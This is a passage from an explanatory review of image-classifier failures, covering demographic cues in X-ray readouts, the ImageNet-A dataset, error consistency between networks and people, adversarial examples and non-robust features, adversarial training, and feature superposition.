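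By contrast, Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together and found that the age gaps in AUC did not narrow. The two results are compatible. If a readout lowers every young patient's disease score by the same amount, more of them fall below the threshold for a diagnosis, but their ranking within the group doesn't change, so neither does the group's AUC. The studies also used different hospitals' X-rays and different readouts, so this may not be the whole explanation. Askari and Golnari's result suggests that their original readouts used demographic information, most likely age, though the removal may also have taken out some medical information.

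Removing everything a probe can decode is therefore not a safe general remedy. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports small differences in performance between groups even where demographic information was easy to decode, and argues that removing it can create new bias. Askari and Golnari's results include a possible example. Before removal, BiomedCLIP's readouts missed disease 2.7 points less often in patients aged 80 and over than in the largest age group, but afterwards they missed it 3.5 points more often.

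## Photographs that many networks get wrong in the same way

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by suspecting a particular cue and designing a test for it. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from the mistakes instead. They collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that people could recognise but ResNet-50 networks misclassified, and called the collection ImageNet-A. Other networks that had not been used to select the photographs also misclassified most of them.

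### Choosing the photographs

ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, such as confusing two similar terriers. The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife.

Two ResNet-50s with slightly different training classified ten crops of each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often each confusion could appear, because a few, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes selected clear pictures that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the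 networks' classifications were checked, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the students kept 80.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, classifiers usually score 90% or more. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-A.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% |
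| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152, a later convolutional network | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a ViT trained on ImageNet | 28.2% |

Changing how ResNet-50 was trained improved accuracy much less than changing the network. Training on stylised images added 0.13 percentage points, and the best of the other augmentations, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy to 7.3%. Pretraining on a dataset about ten times the size of ImageNet raised it to 11.4%.

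The newest of these scores are from 2021, and models trained since then on much larger datasets do far better. The table therefore shows how failures carried over between networks of that period, not how well the best current models perform.

### The cues behind the mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described several recurring mistakes. Many involved the surroundings. The networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. In other cases, the networks applied a class too broadly and labeled metal as a sundial, thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), and keyboards as digital clocks.

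Most of these explanations rest only on inspection and heat maps, but in one case the researchers edited the picture. A network had confidently misclassified it as "banana", but classified it correctly after they changed the colours. Some mistakes don't suggest any single cue. For different frames of a swimming alligator, the answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

### What the low scores measure

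For ImageNet-A, the researchers kept about one in a thousand of the dragonfly pictures they had downloaded, choosing them because networks had failed on them. A score of 2% on the dataset therefore does not mean that a network recognises only 2% of dragonflies.

The score indicates how far networks' errors overlap. If a second network classified 90% of the downloaded pictures correctly and its errors were unrelated to those of the filtering networks, it would also be right on 90% of the pictures they got wrong. A drop to 2% means that the errors overlap heavily. For the same reason, the table is a poor ranking of networks, because the filter puts those that resemble ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Part of DeiT's lead may come from being less similar to ResNet-50 rather than from being a better classifier.

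The errors could also overlap because the pictures are difficult for anyone. The students' estimated accuracy of about 90% is evidence against this, but the students had memorized the classes, and the pictures were selected for being clear. A fairer comparison needs images chosen without regard to whether a network misclassifies them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for such comparisons, called error consistency. Two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, answer the same images. They agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

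*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of the images. If *c*_obs is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

This is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images.

Two models that are each 80% accurate agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they in fact agree on 90%, then

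κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

In that case, both classifiers are wrong on 15% of the images and each is wrong alone on 5%, so they share three quarters of their errors. If their errors were unrelated, they would share one fifth. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation of κ. When the two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

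The measure does not distinguish between wrong labels. If one network labels the alligator a cliff and another labels it a lynx, the measure counts them as agreeing.

### Networks compared with people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and to the people in the earlier shape and texture experiments. They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. The table shows results for the cue-conflict images, where an answer counts as correct only if it matches the shape.

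| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
| Two people, average | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person, average | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person, average | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person, average | 0.066 |

Networks also agreed with each other more than people did on line drawings and silhouettes. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest agreement score, 0.793, despite having different designs and very different numbers of layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks use fairly similar strategies and that people very likely use a different one.

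The scores between networks and people look lower than they should, however, because a large difference in accuracy limits κ. On these images, people were right about 77.5% of the time and ResNet-50 18% of the time. Even if ResNet-50 had failed on every image that a person failed on, the two would have agreed on at most 1 − (0.775 − 0.18) = 40.5% of images. Chance agreement is about 32.4%, so

κ_max ≈ (0.405 − 0.324) / (1 − 0.324) ≈ 0.12.

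ResNet-50's 0.068 is thus more than half the maximum possible, while two people with similar accuracy could have scored close to 1. Networks trained to prefer shape had up to 0.195 consistency with people, but this result is harder to interpret because they also named more shapes correctly, which raises the maximum.

Unequal accuracy does not fully explain the gap, because Geirhos and colleagues still found a large one on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where networks and people were about equally accurate. But this comparison included only two people, and errors were rare.

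### Larger training sets

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 models and 90 people, using 17 sets of altered images such as sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or rotated photographs. Averaged over all 17 sets, consistency with people was 0.208 for ResNet-50, 0.223 for the best ViT trained only on ImageNet, 0.252 for a ResNet trained on 14 million images, and 0.281, the highest score, for a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images. None of the models was as consistent with people as people were with each other.

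In a regression across the models, a larger training set was the strongest predictor of consistency with people, and transformers had a smaller advantage. But a large training set did not guarantee high consistency. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate model on the altered images but had a consistency score of only 0.169. It was also much more accurate than people, and a large accuracy gap in either direction lowers the maximum possible score.

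Training on more data helped most on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, where people were more accurate than the models. On these sets, a model's consistency with people closely tracked its accuracy. This is probably partly because a smaller accuracy gap between models and people allows a higher consistency score. On the other twelve sets, where models outperformed people, more accurate models did not make errors more like people's.

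Many of these differences between models may be noise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. When they recalculated that study's results with confidence intervals, that gap held up, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

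*LAION-C* (2025), a later test of models trained on web-scale data, found that their consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. It collected only one human answer per image, so it has no score for consistency between people for comparison.

### Training data, labels or difficult images

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts. This might also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in others. If the suggestion is right, two different architectures trained on ImageNet should agree more than two copies of one architecture trained on different data. Networks that can learn many kinds of rule should also agree more with each other than with a restricted one, such as a BagNet that uses only 9×9-pixel patches. The table gives error consistency with a standard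 ResNet-50.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions hold in all five columns, though the margins are small for silhouettes in the first comparison and for cue conflicts in the second. Unequal accuracy is a problem here too, because the network trained on stylised images classifies them far better than the standard network does. The 0.09 in the second column was therefore almost certain to be low.

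The experiment also changed the training images drastically. None of these comparisons used two separate collections of ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest by training a ResNet-50 first on Places365, a large collection of scenes, and then on ImageNet. The network scored 1.6% on ImageNet-A, no better than the standard network, but the later ImageNet training might have replaced whatever it had learned from the scenes.

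Networks could also share errors because they learned from the same wrong labels. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) tested this with CIFAR-N, in which different people labelled the same small pictures, giving several sets of labels. Networks trained on different sets still classified images more like each other than like people, so individual labelling mistakes are not the main cause. Mistakes that all the annotators made would appear in every set, so they could still cause shared errors.

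Wrong labels also don't seem to explain why networks make different errors from people. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its errors were not much more like people's than those of a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels.

Difficult images are harder to rule out. Meding and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that all the convolutional networks they examined were right on 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images and wrong on 11.5%, even allowing for label errors. A calculation shows how much consistency such images can produce. Suppose that two networks are each 76% accurate and that their errors on the remaining 42.5% of images are unrelated. Each must then be right on about 70.6% of those, and they agree on

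0.575 + 0.425 × (0.706² + 0.294²) ≈ 82.4%

of all images. Chance agreement at this accuracy is 63.5%, so κ is about 0.52, although the two networks have nothing in common on the images that separate them.

The easy and impossible images are not necessarily as easy or impossible for people. The networks' own answers define the two groups, so a shortcut shared by the networks would also produce them. People could predict with 81.4% accuracy which group an image belonged to, so the difference is visible, but a person who predicts that a network will misclassify an image may still classify it correctly. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* found that people and networks both did worse on images that annotators took longer to label or disagreed about. Images that were difficult by the networks' own measures, such as low confidence, were much less reliably difficult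 for people, so some of the difficulty is specific to networks.

When Meding and colleagues set aside the easy and impossible images, clear differences between networks appeared. A high overall κ can hide these differences.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer in text appear to fail on different images from conventional classifiers, partly because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. On relabelled images with a single valid class, Kisel and colleagues found that the classifier EVA-02 was more accurate than GPT-4o where the original label was right (96.4% against 86.1%) but less accurate where it was wrong (26.8% against 38.3%). The models can also fail differently where the original label was right. For one photograph of a suspension bridge, EVA-02 and two other networks trained on ImageNet's labels answered "pier", while Qwen3-VL answered correctly and GPT-4o answered "steel arch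 bridge".

These models differ from older networks, but that does not make them like people. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, in chart-reading tests, the errors of every model it examined matched people's errors much less well than people's errors matched each other's. This result may not apply to photographs, because reading charts is a different task from recognising objects.

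Vision-language models also repeat their own mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) gave three models the same images several times and asked them to list the objects. It measured repetition with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a model reports or misses exactly the same objects every time. The values ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 for objects in the images and from 0.23 to 0.93 for objects the models made up. Using a second model detected errors better than running the first one again, because the second shared only some of these tendencies.

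### Shared errors and shared representations

Even errors that networks share for no external reason would not prove that their representations are alike. Geirhos and colleagues compare the problem to sorting algorithms, which produce the same ordered list by different steps. They treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. They also cite research showing that copies of one network trained from different random weights often differ substantially inside, even though convolutional networks in general make very similar errors.

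Classifiers with the same representation can make different errors. In the Waterbirds experiments, a new readout removed many errors without changing the representation. Error consistency compares whole classifiers, so it cannot show whether they lack the same information or have it but don't use it.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 pictures per class, but its accuracy on the rest stayed below 2%. On Waterbirds, by contrast, training a new readout on about 500 balanced pictures restored most of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50 may lack the features needed for ImageNet-A, or 30 pictures per class may be too few to correct such varied mistakes. Linear probes trained on a larger set of similar photographs could help distinguish these explanations.

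## Imperceptible changes and predictive patterns that people do not see

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, but researchers can also produce errors by slightly changing the pixels of a correctly classified image until the network's answer changes. If the change stays within a stated limit and the picture still shows the same thing, the result is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimisation procedure to search for small changes that led to a wrong answer, and on ImageNet the altered images looked identical to the originals.

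An image altered to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks with different designs and networks trained on different subsets of the data. Researchers call this transfer. Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed overfitting and extreme non-linearity, but the effects of both should differ from one network to the next, which makes transfer hard to explain.

### Small changes that add up

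Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose that a class score is *w · x*, where *x* is the list of *n* input numbers, and that each number may change by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by

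ε Σ_i |*w_i*| = ε *m n*.

A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 2/255 per number, the score rises by

(2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8.

Suppose a linear two-class classifier takes 150,528 numbers as input, and every weight has a size of 0.01. Moving each number by two of its 255 steps in the direction that raises the score shifts the score by (2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8, which multiplies the odds by more than 130,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only (2/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03. A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still misclassify an image altered by a pattern no stronger than that noise.

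Goodfellow and colleagues expected a deep network to behave like a single weighted sum for small changes to its input, even though it isn't one. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss changes with each input number, then raises or lowers every number by ε, whichever increases the loss. Applying this once to a photograph, with ε no larger than the smallest brightness difference in an ordinary digital image, changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". In a test on handwritten digits, ε was much larger, at 0.25, but people could still read the digits easily. A network misclassified 89.4% of these altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

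They also attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, for which the method finds the most damaging change exactly. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is a pattern made up of the signs of the classifier's weights, which it had learned from real 3s and 7s, but people could not see that the pattern had anything to do with either digit.

If the direction of a change matters more than the starting image, adding one pattern to many different images should cause many of them to be misclassified. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) confirmed this with barely visible patterns, each of which made a network misclassify most natural images. The same patterns also caused errors in other networks.

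The assumption of linearity is at best approximate. Networks of this kind are made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that even a small alteration crosses many of them, more in the fast gradient sign direction than in a random one. An image and its altered version therefore don't lie on the same piece. The sum could still work roughly as described if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. But the argument doesn't explain why a network would learn weights that respond to a pattern people can't interpret.

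### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn these weights because the patterns really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

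E[*y · f(x)*] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted alteration δ of each image, that is, if

E[min_δ *y · f(x + δ)*] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

An invented example shows how a small change can reverse one feature but only weaken another that is equally useful. Suppose that one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well, and after scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can change either measurement by 0.2, the first one's usefulness drops to 0.57, but the second one's drops to −0.71, which means it now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training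 does not discourage reliance on the second measurement. The best linear classifier gives it ten times the weight of the first because its values are smaller.

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, so that ordinary training could not learn them. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until a robust network, one already trained to resist alterations, produced nearly the same final activations for both. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Features that the robust network ignored should have stayed as they were in the unrelated image, and so should no longer have predicted the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way using an ordinary network.

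The table shows accuracy on the original test images. The size of an alteration here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An alteration of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by about 2.3/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Alterations up to 0.25 | Alterations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
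| Against alterations, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the network kept 48.2% accuracy under the smaller alterations, although its own training included no defense against them. The content of the training images therefore affects how vulnerable a network becomes. This network was still much less robust than the one used to build the images, and later critics examined that gap.

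### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested directly whether adversarial alterations carry information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabeled it as that class. They chose the targets at random in one version of the dataset and used the next class on the list in the other, so that every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, nearly all the labels in the first version and all those in the second look wrong.

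They trained new networks on these images and tested those networks on unaltered, correctly labeled images. Restricted ImageNet, the second collection in the table, groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

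CIFAR-10 gives the clearer comparison because its ten classes are the same size, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet is less balanced because more than half of the ImageNet classes it combines are dogs.

The second version provides the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible content of these pictures would label cats as deer and be wrong on every test image. To recognise unaltered cats, the new network had to learn from pictures of birds altered towards "cat". Only the alterations linked those pictures to real cats, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If the alterations had merely exploited a flaw in the first network, training on them should have taught the new network nothing about real cats.

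The new networks also learned some of the visible rule. On CIFAR-10, 16.2% of their answers matched the shifted label. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with alterations made for a robust network, which should contain few non-robust features. Only 5.8% of the answers then matched the correct labels, while 65.5% matched the shifted labels, as expected if the networks had learned from the visible content.

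With random targets, the robust network's alterations still produced 25.2% accuracy. Even a small alteration can change robust features slightly, and a network can learn from these changes over thousands of pictures. This leakage may account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the first version, but it cannot account for the 43.7% in the second, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Critics also suggested that the second network was just copying the first, whose answers had supplied all the labels. In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the experiment also works when the second network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. It could still be copying the first network's features, but this would fit their hypothesis, because useless features would not have helped it classify real images.

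The patterns do not seem specific to one test set either. The two kinds of network scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected.

### Why the same alteration fools different networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by suggesting that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested two simpler classifiers on them. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed less often, 54.3% of the time, with a much less linear classifier based on distances from stored points, again counting only cases where both were wrong.

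Non-robust features could explain why the same alteration can fool different networks. If fine patterns in photographs predict "cat", two networks trained on different samples of those photographs will probably both learn the patterns, and an alteration that adds them will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They used a ResNet-50 to alter pictures so that it would assign each one to the next class, labelled the pictures with that class, and trained each architecture on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. This is what the hypothesis predicts, though five architectures are a small sample.

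Shared non-robust features may also cause some of the errors that ImageNet networks have in common on unaltered photographs, though none of these experiments measured how many.

### Alterations that teach a new network nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples don't depend on predictive features. Its method alters an image so that one network gives the wrong answer while other networks, trained in the same way from different random weights, still give the right one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples and their target labels scored 62.0% when the targets were random and 33.4% when each target was the next class. Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as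 guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features. As long as some do, a network will stay vulnerable unless training discourages it from using those features. They also regard the result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the alterations that did not transfer to other networks.

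Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random weights and compared the copies' average answer before and after the alteration:

score = change in the copies' answer / usual difference between their answers to natural images of the two classes.

A score near 1 means the copies respond as though the image now belonged to the new class. A score near 0 means the alteration worked on the attacked network but hardly affected the copies. Crawford and colleagues call such an alteration an adversarial bug. The table shows results for two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, with the limit applied to each number in the image separately. The columns for bugs give the share of successful alterations with a score below 0.10.

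| Largest change | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: bugs | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, but when an attacker could make larger changes, nearly all successful alterations also affected the copies. The bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured examples made by Nakkiran's method, the attacked network went back to predicting the original class in 85.7% of cases. After the same changes, it still assigned ordinary adversarial examples to their target class 95.1% of the time.

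The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. However, it did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to affect the features that the copies shared, which averaged about 0.013 per number. Adversarial training raised this average to 0.051.

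The score assumes that bugs are not shared by all copies of a network, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge. The copies have the same design and training procedure, so a flaw common to all such networks would count as a feature of the data, and the score probably underestimates the number of bugs. It also doesn't explain where the bugs come from. One proposed source of adversarial errors is interference between features whose directions overlap.

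### Patterns that are useful only for some kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can predict labels without being of much use for anything else. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build one set of CIFAR-10 pictures from a robust network and another from an ordinary one. On each set, they trained one network with labels and others without, by matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then measured how accurately a linear probe on each network's representation classified ordinary test images, and divided that by the accuracy of a probe on a network trained the same way on ordinary photographs.

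The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the pictures with robust features and 0.307 for those with non-robust features, although the two sets had been about equally useful when training used labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

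The results on transfer are good evidence that networks don't all learn the same non-robust features. The ratios are harder to interpret because, in the pictures built from an ordinary network, most of the visible content comes from an unrelated photograph and only a faint pattern matches the label. A network trained without labels to fill in hidden patches is likely to learn the visible content rather than the faint pattern. It could therefore do badly even if the pattern occurs in every real photograph of the class. Ilyas and colleagues' definition also requires only that a feature predict the label, and the results from Li and colleagues' networks trained on labels confirm that these features do.

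Their criticism of the robustified pictures is more damaging. They found that a network trained on such pictures classified only about 12% of the test images correctly under a stronger attack that could change each number by up to 4/255. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network they had used to build the pictures.

To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robustified pictures to build a third set. These pictures mostly looked like the unrelated images they started from, as pictures built from an ordinary network do. The network had evidently still learned non-robust features, even though the robustified pictures were supposed to have none. The first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues therefore shows that changing the training images can reduce vulnerability, but not that their method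 cleanly separates robust from non-robust features. The relabelling experiment doesn't depend on that separation.

### Training against the alterations

Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. Each round of adversarial training searches for the change to each training image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version that mixed altered and ordinary digits. The network's error on new altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, which fits the calculation above, since random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

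Ilyas and colleagues analyzed the effect mathematically in a simple case with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves. In this case, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as though every measurement varied more than it does. This most affects measurements that vary little. In the example with cats and dogs, adding 0.25 to both variances would reduce the weight of the first measurement from 1 to 0.8 and that of the second from 10 to about 0.4. The classifier loses some useful evidence, which helps explain why accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.3% to 90.8%.

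Adversarial training also changes the representation. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted an unrelated image to match the activations of a training image. The adjusted image came to resemble the training image when the network was adversarially trained, but still looked much like the unrelated one when the network was ordinary. An ordinary network can therefore give nearly the same representation to two images that look quite different to a person. Engstrom and colleagues studied this effect in another 2019 paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, and described the representations of robust networks as approximately invertible, meaning that one can recover a recognisable version of the image from them.

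An ordinary network still encodes visible properties, since probes can decode many of them. Its final activations also depend heavily on patterns that people don't notice, and an attacker can reproduce the activations with those patterns alone. Adversarial training reduces that dependence, but it doesn't make a network process images as people do in every respect, and in Kim and colleagues' tests it even weakened the recognition of outlines.

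Adversarial training also leaves many errors. Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for comparison rather than to set a record, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.8% on unaltered images to 61.6% on images altered by up to 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% at the same limit, using much more computation and a stronger attack. Even that is far below the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

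### Whether people are sensitive to the alterations

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to people. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric phenomenon", because these features predict labels as well as any others and relying on them is wrong only by a human standard of similarity. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) disputes that the features are incomprehensible. It proposes that the alterations contain features people could identify, and that these explain both transfer and the success of training on apparently wrong labels. If so, the second network learned about cats from faint traces of features that people also use.

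People may also respond to alterations that they don't consciously notice. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered to push networks towards different classes, and asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

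The effect was small, and people had to choose between two pictures that did not look like cats. An alteration that makes a network confidently wrong only biases a person's guess. But people still did better than chance, so at least some of the patterns that mislead networks also affect human vision.

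## Interference between features as a cause of adversarial errors

One explanation for adversarial errors is that images contain non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a small change can reverse. Another is that features interfere with each other because of how the network stores them. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and small changes to many features can add up to a larger change in the score of one. An attacker could exploit this even if every feature were reliable evidence on its own.

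### More features than dimensions

Suppose that a layer represents features along directions *v_1*, *v_2* and so on, each of length one, and that *a_i* is the strength of feature *i* in a given image. The representation is *h* = Σ_i *a_i v_i*. A later layer can read feature *j* by multiplying *h* by *v_j*, which gives

*v_j · h* = *a_j* + Σ_{i≠j} *a_i* (*v_j · v_i*).

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature *j*. A layer with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than *d* features, some of them must overlap.

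The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts overlapping features as a superposition only if a single decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. This is possible because most features are absent from most images. For example, a layer with one dimension can store two features, one as positive numbers and the other as negative ones. If the two rarely occur together, the sign shows which is present, and a decoder that replaces negative values with zero can recover both almost perfectly. By contrast, the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

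A decoder can also remove weak interference by subtracting a constant before it replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 others, and that the decoder subtracts 0.15. If one of the 40 is present at strength 1, the interference is 0.1 and the decoder removes it. If an attacker adds 0.05 of each, the interference is 40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is too large for the decoder to remove completely. Natural images almost never activate all 40 at once, so training does little to make the network robust to this kind of attack.

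### Four classes in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has four classes and a layer with two dimensions. The input is four numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network multiplies each number by its class's direction and adds the results. It then computes each class's score as the dot product of this sum with that class's direction.

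| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Original evidence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Altered evidence | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Altered score | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.42 |

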